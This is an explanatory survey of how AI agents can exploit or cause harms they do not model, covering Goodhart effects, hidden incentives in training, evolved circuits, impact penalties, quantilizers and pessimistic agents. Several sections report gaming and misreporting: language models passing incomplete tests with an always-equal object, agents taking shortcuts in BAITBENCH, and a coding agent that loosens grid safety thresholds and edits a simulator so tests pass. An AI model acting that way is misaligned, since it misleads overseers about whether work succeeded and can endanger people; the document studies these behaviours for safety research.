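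Now suppose the agent knows how much harm each plan does and wants to avoid it, so it takes the plan with the highest R − H. This score has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r), and its expected maximum is √(2 − 2r) · mₙ. On average, half of that comes from high task value and half from low harm. An agent that exploits the channel maximises R + H, and the same reasoning applies with a plus sign. The expected harm is then:

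- r · mₙ for the ignorant agent;
- −√((1 − r)/2) · mₙ for the agent that avoids harm;
- √((1 + r)/2) · mₙ for the agent that exploits the channel.

Suppose a knowing agent would exploit the channel with probability p and avoid harm otherwise. Ignorance gives less expected harm when

r < p · √((1 + r)/2) − (1 − p) · √((1 − r)/2)

which means that

p > [r + √((1 − r)/2)] / [√((1 + r)/2) + √((1 − r)/2)]

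The number of plans cancels out of this condition. The table shows the expected harm for 100 plans and the break-even value of p.

| Correlation r | Ignorant | Avoids harm | Exploits | Ignorance does less harm if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.25 | −2.17 | 1.25 | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | −1.77 | 1.77 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 2.17 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | −0.56 | 2.44 | 94% |

At r = 0.9, the ignorant agent already does nearly as much harm as an agent that is trying to cause it, so ignorance prevents very little harm. Ignorance looks much better when the task happens to favour clean plans, as when a factory saves money by wasting less.

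These thresholds count only the harm, but owners might also care about the task. An agent that avoids harm gives up some task value, half of the expected amount at r = 0.5. If the owners value a unit of R as much as they mind a unit of H, they should compare the agents on R − H. An exploiting agent scores zero on average, because it produces as much harm as task value. The break-even becomes p = 1 − √((1 − r)/2), which is 29% at r = 0, 50% at r = 0.5 and 78% at r = 0.9.

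The model leaves out agents that know about the harm but are indifferent to it. They pick the same plan as an ignorant agent, so including them doesn't change whether ignorance is better. Only the ratio of exploiters to avoiders matters. At r = 0.5, exploiters have to be 2.7 times as likely as avoiders before ignorance reduces expected harm, and at r = 0.9 they have to be about 15 times as likely. This assumes that harm never helps with the task, as it did in the night shift example.

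A bigger omission is the rare catastrophic plan that only an agent looking for it would find, which is what worries people who favour narrow knowledge. In the model, an exploiting agent can do only somewhat more harm than an avoiding one can prevent. Suppose instead that r = 0 and one plan in 100 would do 1,000 units of harm but is unremarkable for the task. An exploiting agent takes that plan every time. The ignorant agent takes it one time in 100, for an expected harm of 10. Ignorance is now better if p is above about 1.2%. For larger catastrophes the threshold approaches 1%, or 1/n in general.

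This calculation supports ignorance quite strongly, but it assumes that the catastrophic plan has no special appeal. If that plan is also the most productive, the ignorant agent also takes it every time. CFCs were closer to this case, because their inertness made them both useful and harmful.

The normal distribution makes extreme harm rare, and research on Goodhart's law suggests that this matters a lot. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the owners care about R − H, then R is a measure of what they want, and its error is H. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with a normally distributed error, the correlation between measure and goal fades only very slowly as the measure increases. If huge errors are much more common, the two can become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. A correlation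 of 0.99 is then good enough to select the top 14% of options, but selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Taking the best of 100 plans is roughly a selection of the top 1%.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a theorem for errors that are independent of the goal and have a much heavier tail. As the required score rises, the expected value of the goal falls back to the average over all options, because a very high score nearly always comes from one huge error. For the ignorant agent, this would mean that a plan with an extremely high R gets it from some extreme harm, and is no better for the owners on balance than a plan picked at random. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and find the same kind of effect when extreme values of both the goal and the error are rare. But they also construct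 an example with a heavy-tailed error in which too much optimisation makes the outcome worse.

We rarely know r or the tails in advance. A correlation estimated from ordinary plans may not hold for the unusual ones that a strong optimiser finds, and many patterns of harm fit the same correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) addresses a version of this problem by training agents against the worst reward function consistent with a given correlation. In their experiments, this improved worst-case results compared with an earlier method that relies on a single fixed reward.

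### Harm that only the objective leaves out

An agent is indifferent to a harm that its world model includes but its objective leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) warned that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables in a problem "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

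*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an article on the Alignment Forum, questions how general this warning is. The warning is probably right when a system pushes the variables in its objective to values that would not occur naturally, but less obviously right when they only need to reach ordinary values. For example, a plant controller with a modest quota may have no reason to do anything extreme.

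Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of Russell's claim. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

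This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but measure only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes they measure.

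Their robot is a black box, and the theorem doesn't require it to know about the attributes it sacrifices. Suppose a plant controller learns that switching off a pump leaves more electricity for production. It will switch off the pump even if its world model doesn't include the waste water that the pump cleans. An agent can drive an attribute to its minimum without knowing that the attribute exists, as long as it knows of an action that trades the attribute for something in its objective. In the correlation model, competition for shared resources raises r. This weakens the argument that a system with narrow knowledge can do harm only by bad luck.

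*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives more reason to think that ignorance limits harm. It studies objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, and it compares two extremes. A policy with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences is useless but harmless, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, so on that definition a very capable agent can do worse than one that knows nothing.

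Marklund and colleagues then calculate that a designer would have to give a very capable agent at least D/q bits of information about human preferences to avoid catastrophe. q is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If q is one in a million and D is 2.3 bits, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. They expect D to be far larger in practice. For an agent that writes and runs a company's software, specifying even one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

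That conclusion depends on how much an agent can generalise. The basic theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem groups similar outcomes, but still allows no generalisation from one group to another. Real systems generalise better than this, and whether the required amount of information is prohibitive may depend on how much better.

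Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with very little information about preferences can beat the best uninformed policy if its optimisation is weak enough and its objective is well chosen. But the restriction they study keeps all of the agent's behaviour close to uninformed behaviour, whereas a system with narrow knowledge can know almost everything about its own domain.

In the paper's main example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. To make this plan, the agent has to know that looser thresholds mean fewer shutdowns, but not what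 the shutdowns protect.

In such cases the ignorant agent and the indifferent agent do the same damage, but penalising the harm can change only the indifferent agent's plan. To change the ignorant agent's plan, its owners would have to teach it about the harm or penalise something it does model, such as switching off the pump.

Someone has to notice the harm before anyone can correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can get steady improvements by repeatedly revising the robot's objective to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

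### Influence without an incentive

An agent can also steer systematically towards a harm that its objective gives it no incentive to cause. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) makes this point in response to an early version of Everitt and colleagues' proposal for recommenders, in which the system predicts clicks as if users still had their original opinions.

Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game in which an AI system chooses opponents for new players and tries to maximise what they spend. If a new player loses to a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon, the player may conclude that the weapon decided the fight, and buy one. To remove the system's incentive to arrange such fights, the designers make it predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

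This works if the trick changes only the ranking. Suppose players choose between a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better in play. Players who keep their original ranking would buy the cheaper one, so the system gains nothing by showing off the flashy sword.

A comment under the article gives another case in which the proposal helps. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Users have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but those who do are hooked and click on all the panda posts that follow. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary click-maximiser chooses pandas. A system that ignores the change in the user's opinion expects only about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it chooses cats.

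The designers' correction can fail if the expensive weapon is a mace, because watching a skilled opponent use it also teaches the player how to fight with one. The player's ranking and skills then change together, and the system never observes a player who has learned to use the mace but still ranks the weapons as before. Its data therefore can't show which change leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the new skills, it will predict that players with their original ranking would buy the mace anyway. It will then match new players against opponents with maces, just as it would have without the correction.

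One of the researchers behind the proposal conceded in a reply that the agent could still influence the variable as a side effect, and said this was why they had added "instrumental" to "control incentive". Another reply called the problem more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

Suppose a matchmaking system has no concept of how players rank weapons, but models their skills and has learned that players who practise against a mace tend to buy one. It will arrange fights against a mace for every new player, and those players will overrate the mace, just as they would if the system were trying to mislead them.

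## How training can exploit a channel that the agent does not model

An agent that chooses actions by predicting their results cannot exploit a consequence it does not know about. But many AI systems learn their behaviour by trial and error. A training program lets the system try actions, measures a reward, and makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely. Neither the program nor the system needs to represent why the reward was high. The matchmaking system predicted which players would buy a mace, but trial and error can work without any prediction.

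### One update with numbers

Suppose a learner runs the chemical plant and chooses between two valve settings, A and B. It has no world model. Its whole policy is one number, θ, and it picks B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At the start p is 10%, which makes θ about −2.20. Setting A earns a reward of 10. Setting B would earn 9 through the effects the engineers know about, but it also warms a pipe that nobody has considered. The warm pipe adds 3 units of output, so B earns 12.

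REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts a policy directly in the direction that raised reward. After each trial it changes θ by

step size × reward × (slope of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to θ)

The slope is 1 − p = 0.9 when the learner has chosen B, and −p = −0.1 when it has chosen A. In 100 trials, the learner tries B about 10 times and A about 90 times. With a step size of 1, the average change in θ is

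(10 × 12 × 0.9 − 90 × 10 × 0.1) / 100 = (108 − 90) / 100 = 0.18

This raises p from 10% to 11.7%. Without the warm pipe, B would have earned 9, the average change would have been −0.09, and p would have fallen to 9.2%. If every later batch also matches the average, p passes 50% at the eighth update and 90% at the fourteenth.

In general, the average change is the step size times p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between B and A. The formula doesn't include the reason for the difference, so the same difference produces the same average change whether it comes through a hidden channel or a known one.

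Training by trial and error mostly finds exploits that are close to what the system already does. In the formula, p never changes if the learner never tries B. If it tries B once in 10,000 trials, the first update raises θ by only about 0.0002. A planner that knew about the pipe could choose B without having tried it.

### An outer loop that rewards a change in the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their scores by changing the situations they will face later. A University of Cambridge notice for a seminar on an early version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, gives the example of a system that predicts when someone wants coffee. The system learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, then learns to wake them when they try to sleep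 in, which makes its prediction come true.

In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the learner's reward in the current round and subtracts 1 in the next. The learner's policy is again a single number, and it can't see its previous move. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE and gave future rewards no weight. It learned to defect, as they wanted, and so didn't sacrifice present reward to improve its later situation.

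They then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals the learners often cooperated more than they defected.

The outer loop scored each learner only on the last round of the interval, so it could favour cooperation without adding up rewards over time. A learner that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the previous round, so it scores 0, while a habitual defector scores −1/2. A cooperator that switches to defecting scores 1/2 once and −1/2 from then on. The outer loop copied high-scoring policies, which had often improved their own starting position.

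An outer loop isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the reward that followed each action. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, even though it too gave future rewards no weight. This required starting conditions that favoured cooperation, and without them it always learned to defect.

The same study introduced the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later reran. Each recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the next click, with no training target for how its suggestions change users. In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained 20 recommenders with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate networks every ten steps.

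With the copying, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience. Some change was built into the simulation, but among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with copying changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. This suggests that the outer loop selected for the changes themselves as well as for better prediction. Below 60% accuracy, copying was associated with smaller changes.

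### Circuits that used the laboratory around them

A physical example is harder to dismiss as something the programmers built into a simulation. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 logic cells, each with a delay of a few nanoseconds, and no clock or other timing component. The tones' periods were about 100,000 times longer than a cell's delay, and many people thought the task was impossible.

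The algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing a circuit. It loaded every circuit onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. Circuits with higher scores contributed more to the next generation, and random mutations were added. The algorithm had no description of the physics of silicon. After about 4,100 generations it had a circuit whose output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

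Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by fixing the others at constant values. The working part used only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance. He suggested that such cells might act through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't know which. The selection process had used a channel that neither the algorithm nor its designer had a model of.

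Channels can also run outside the circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes attempts to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. These signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond sampling period to earn the circuits a good score.

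The scoring rule had made this easier. Layzell had found that rewarding only the frequency and strength of oscillation gave evolution nothing to start from, so he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was noise. Evolution could then reach either a real oscillator or a radio through small improvements.

Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation could not have produced a new sensor in this way, because a simulated circuit can respond only to effects that the programmers include. Training in a simulation therefore cannot exploit many of the real world's hidden channels, though it may reward behavior that exploits mistakes in the simulator.

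### What language models know about their exploits

Unlike a policy that consists of one number, a language model is large enough to contain a world model, and it may learn about an exploit that training has already started to reward.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that models without a reasoning step exploited surface features of their reward, such as bullet lists. Models that reasoned before answering used subtler tricks, such as engagement bait. A model doesn't need to understand the reward to write more bullet lists, but its behaviour alone can't show whether it understands the reward.

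Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested this more directly in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained open-weight models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The models saw only the programming problem, not the tests or a list of loopholes. The researchers used a fuller set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether each program really worked.

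The researchers showed a model fixed programs at various points in training and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why they might accept a wrong answer. In the main experiment, the model's scores on these questions passed a set threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained cheating, defined as cheating in at least 25% of programs in two consecutive evaluations, began only at about step 164. This order counts against the idea that training made cheating a habit before the model knew anything about it.

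Isolated cheating started earlier, though. In one example from step 40, the model used the equality trick and reasoned that its answer was correct. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. In a fixed set of cheating programs, the share that the model defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. So the reward was already reinforcing the trick while the model still mostly mistook it for a correct solution.

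A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it knows about a loophole. About a third of the loopholes the model recognized when asked directly were missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. The questions may have prompted some of that recognition, so Beigi and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity. When they removed the patterns associated with the three kinds of knowledge, cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. Knowledge of the loophole seems to have contributed to the cheating, at least in coding tasks with these known loopholes.

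Trained agents that cheat often know they are cheating. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven coding agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut, such as looking up a target value from nearly identical training data. The judges classified 57.1% of runs as cheating. In cheating runs on which both judges agreed, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47.1% of its 34 such runs. Models don't always write down what they recognise, so these runs are weak evidence of ignorance, but they show that an agent can cheat without any visible sign that it knows.

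### Rewarded accidents and unmeasured harms

Suppose valve setting B also releases 100 units of a toxin that the reward doesn't measure. The average change in θ is still 0.18, and it would be the same for a million units. The learner still moves towards B because of the warm pipe.

Trial and error can also teach an agent to avoid a harm it does not model, but only if the harm lowers the reward. If the toxin corroded the pumps and reduced output by 3 units, B's reward would fall back to 9 and training would make B rarer. An exploit raises the reward by definition, but a harm lowers it only if the harm interferes with the task or somebody measures it, and people don't set up measurements for harms they haven't thought of.

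*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately creates this kind of gap in one experiment. A language model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits and write out all twelve, but the reward checks only the last pair. A model can get that pair right by copying a hint, which earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the reward can't correct an error in the first ten digits.

Under continued training, ignorance of a consequence therefore does more to prevent a system from avoiding it than from exploiting it. In the night shift example, the ignorant controller that planned ahead stayed with plan A. A controller trained on total output, including the later night shift, would move towards plan D, the dirtiest, if it sometimes tried D. It would cause the harm that the informed, indifferent controller chose, but without predicting that harm.

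Training favours pollution only as far as pollution, or something that comes with it, brings reward, so it doesn't make the controller hostile or teach it to use an unknown channel that leads only to harm. If plans A and D produced the same output in the long run, D's extra pollution would not make D more likely.

Measuring the harm helps only if the result arrives while training can still use it. The damage from CFCs took decades to appear, which is too late for a learner rewarded at the end of each week. A learner also can't learn from a rare catastrophe until one has happened.

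### When selection stops or conditions change

A policy that is frozen after training no longer changes, so it can't learn new exploits. The valve controller will still choose B nine times out of ten, but it won't learn to exploit a second hidden channel. Freezing therefore restores some of the protection that ignorance gives against exploitation, but it doesn't remove exploits the policy has already learned.

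But selection can continue outside the policy. Prasad and colleagues tested agents that repeatedly edited their programs and checked the score, a form of trial and error that doesn't change the underlying model. A company that runs several frozen recommenders and keeps whichever gets the most clicks does by hand what Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did.

Exploits that come from selection without a model tend to be fragile. Thompson's circuit worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when he warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. One of Bird and Layzell's oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Others depended on the oscilloscope that was measuring them.

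If selection continues after a disruption, the exploit can recover. When Thompson moved his best circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, but 100 more generations restored perfect performance. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, closing two of the three loopholes led the model to concentrate on the remaining one. Rewarding it on the full tests cut cheating from 40% of programs to 3%. But when the researchers brought back the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 the first time.

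The language model probably recovered quickly partly because of what it had learned about the tests, since its ability to recognise the loopholes hardly changed while the full tests suppressed the cheating. Thompson's algorithm had no such knowledge, but it kept a population of varied circuits, and one of them scored within 0.1% of perfect at the new position before evolution resumed. A frozen policy with neither advantage would be much less likely to keep an exploit working through many changes. Richens and Everitt's theorem supports this, because it shows that an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have a causal model of whatever affects the reward. If a frozen system's exploit keeps working after its surroundings change in several ways, that is some evidence that the system models the channel.

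## Ways to avoid harms the agent cannot foresee

The careful plant controller added 2 units of expected harm for an unfamiliar process, so it rejected plan A without knowing what was wrong with it. Researchers have proposed more systematic ways to provide this kind of protection. Some methods penalise an agent for changing the world, and some make it more cautious about anything unusual. Others rely on a person or a second system that has the knowledge the agent lacks and can step in.

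### Penalties for changing the world

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward when the agent changes the world more than some baseline course would. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form

reward = R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the world, R is the task reward the designers wrote, and b is the baseline state, for example the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far s is from b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Designers like this approach because they don't have to list every possible harm. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad than good.

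One choice of d is relative reachability. The agent works out how easily it could reach each state it knows of, first from b and then from s, and d is the average loss of reachability. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), the simplest measure of reachability is the highest probability that any policy ever reaches the state. Suppose an agent breaks a vase that is intact in half of the states the agent could have reached. The agent can no longer reach those states, so d is 0.5.

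Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of n auxiliary goals:

d(s, b) = (1/n) · Σ |Vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(b)|

where Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could achieve goal i starting from s. If there are four goals, and breaking the vase lowers one value from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the others alone, the penalty is 0.2. A gain of the same size would cost just as much.

An agent that plans with its own world model must also use that model to predict the penalty. If the model doesn't include the vase, a room with an intact vase and a room with a broken one are the same state, so the agent predicts no penalty for breaking it. In the ignorant plant controller's model, pollution adds the same amount to d under every plan, so it cancels out when plans are compared, just as the expected harm did. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that these methods depend heavily on how the agent represents the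 world, and that many agents represent only what matters for their task.

An impact penalty can still prevent an unknown harm by accident, for example by making the controller burn less coal. But it can also make things worse. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of waste, whether or not the waste is toxic. Suppose two reactions each give 10 units of output, and one releases 4 tonnes of toxic waste while the other releases 6 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per tonne, they score 10 − 4λ and 10 − 6λ. No value of λ makes the controller prefer the harmless reaction. It prefers the toxic one for any λ between 0 and 2.5, and above 2.5 it shuts the plant down.

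The evidence that impact penalties work comes mostly from very simple environments. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that relative reachability is hard to apply to anything more complex than a grid world, where an agent moves between squares on a small map. Lindner and colleagues mention later work that scaled attainable utility preservation to more complex environments, but still list the choice of baseline, distance and λ as unsolved problems.

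### When an agent predicts too much

If an agent can avoid only the side effects it predicts, better prediction should make it safer. Lindner and colleagues call prediction "fundamental to minimizing side effects", but they also describe how prediction can stop an agent from acting at all.

Many real environments are chaotic. A robot that crosses a room changes the weather some weeks later. If it could predict this, it would find that every action takes the world far from the baseline, and with a large λ it would do nothing. If the designers lower λ until the robot moves, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage, because d may not distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. The useful range of λ can also be small, so lowering it in fixed steps can lead straight from a robot that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

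A robot that knew nothing about the weather would not have this problem. But Lindner and colleagues reject limiting what the agent can predict, and argue that an agent with very accurate predictions needs a more intelligent penalty. One option is to describe the world more coarsely, as a sales forecaster might model total demand rather than individual customers. This helps only partly, because coarse descriptions also contain chaotic effects, and an advanced system may do better by refining its description. Another option is to compare probabilities. The weather is uncertain whatever the robot does, so crossing a room may hardly change the probability of a storm, even if it changes which storm occurs. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea.

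The choice of baseline causes problems even when the agent's predictions are perfect. Doing nothing is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot, but not for a car already on a motorway. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty for departing from the baseline.

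Designers can prevent this by restarting the baseline from the previous state at every step, but then the robot also loses its reason to undo harm. For example, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase in the hall unless the robot closes the door. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing it. Whatever the baseline, someone still has to tell the robot which changes matter.

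### Sampling from trusted behaviour

A quantilizer needs no model of the harm. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. It works as follows:

1. The designers choose a distribution D over actions that they trust, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it.
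2. The agent ranks the actions by how well it expects them to do at the task.
3. It keeps the top fraction q of D and discards the rest.
4. It picks at random from what is left, in proportion to D.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates. The system could do so by making people die of something else first. A maximiser would take that option if it scored best, but a quantilizer is unlikely to, because people almost never act that way.

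The guarantee follows from the fact that keeping a fraction q of the distribution can make any action at most 1/q times more likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a lemma. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

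Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows c and the agent's world model leaves it out.

The table applies this to a harm that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring under the trusted distribution. It assumes very many actions and, as in the earlier model of correlated harm, a standard normal distribution of task value.

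| q | Average task value | Chance of the harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.001 roughly doubles the task value and makes the worst-case harm a hundred times more likely.

In the earlier example, one of 100 plans would do 1,000 units of harm. If that plan is also the most productive, a maximiser that doesn't know about the harm always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that gives all the plans equal weight picks at random from the ten most productive, so it chooses the harmful plan one time in ten, for an expected harm of 100. Picking at random from all the plans would give an expected harm of 10, so 100 is the most the bound allows. This is still a tenth of the maximiser's harm, and the quantilizer achieves it without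 knowing which plan is dangerous.

The randomness is essential. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent tends to settle on a single action if it instead adds a bonus for ordinary actions to the task reward and takes the action with the highest total. If that action causes a hidden harm, the agent causes it every time, however rarely people would have taken the action.

### What the quantilizer's guarantee leaves out

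The bound depends on harm never being negative. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other half has a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the average cost is zero. If the costly half happens to score better on the task, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half, and its expected cost is 1,000. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee. If the hidden losses are limited but the gains are not, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has the best guarantee. Quantilizers have the best guarantee when actions can be much worse than they look, but not much better.

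Repeated decisions weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and a person would make all three one time in a billion. A quantilizer that makes each choice separately with q = 0.01 can multiply that probability by 100 each time, raising it to one in a thousand. If it chose all three together as a single plan, the limit would be one in ten million. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A later article, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so the computation need not be much harder than ordinary optimisation.

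Someone also has to choose q and judge how harmful the trusted distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe even if you can't vouch for any particular apple. It leaves open how to estimate the expected error and how to decide how much risk to accept.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a reward that was a poor substitute for the real goal. In one, a hopping robot is meant to move forward and stay upright, but its reward is how far it leans forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leans forward and falls over. In another, a pinball player is meant to score well without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce forever and keep scoring. Carey had 3,835 human demonstrations for the hopping robot and 380 for pinball, and trained each quantilizer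 only on the fraction q of them with the highest substitute reward.

The quantilizers did better at the real goal than the reward maximisers in all three tasks. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in the hopping robot task, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task. The results suggest that staying close to human behaviour prevents some bad outcomes, but they are only weak evidence that an agent can do much better than humans and keep that protection.

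### Assuming the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that considers many world models at once and plans for the worst of the plausible ones. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At each step, the agent

1. updates the probability it gives each world model in the light of what it has observed;
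2. takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a share β of its belief;
3. works out, for each policy, the expected reward in whichever of these models is worst for that policy;
4. follows the policy with the best worst case, or hands the decision to a mentor.

The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent is more likely to let the mentor decide when it estimates that the mentor might earn much more reward than the agent would in its own worst case. It always lets the mentor decide when the worst-case reward is zero for every policy.

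Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. Take any such event E, and imagine a world model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Since E has never happened, no observation can count against this suspicious model any more than against the true one. If β is high enough, the suspicious model is always among those the agent considers. The worst case of causing E is then zero, so the agent either does something else or asks its mentor. Let w_E be the probability the agent gives the suspicious model at the start. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time on its own is at most

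(1 − β) / w_E

The agent doesn't need to know what is bad about E, and its designers don't need to be able to describe E. But the agent needs a huge number of suspicions that it has no evidence for, and each may start with a tiny probability. If w_E is one in a million, β must be at least 99.999999% for the bound to fall to 1%. If β is 95%, the theorem guarantees nothing unless w_E is above 5%. Cohen and Hutter reply that a period under the mentor's control can help, because as the true model gains probability, the suspicious one gains in proportion, as long as E hasn't happened.

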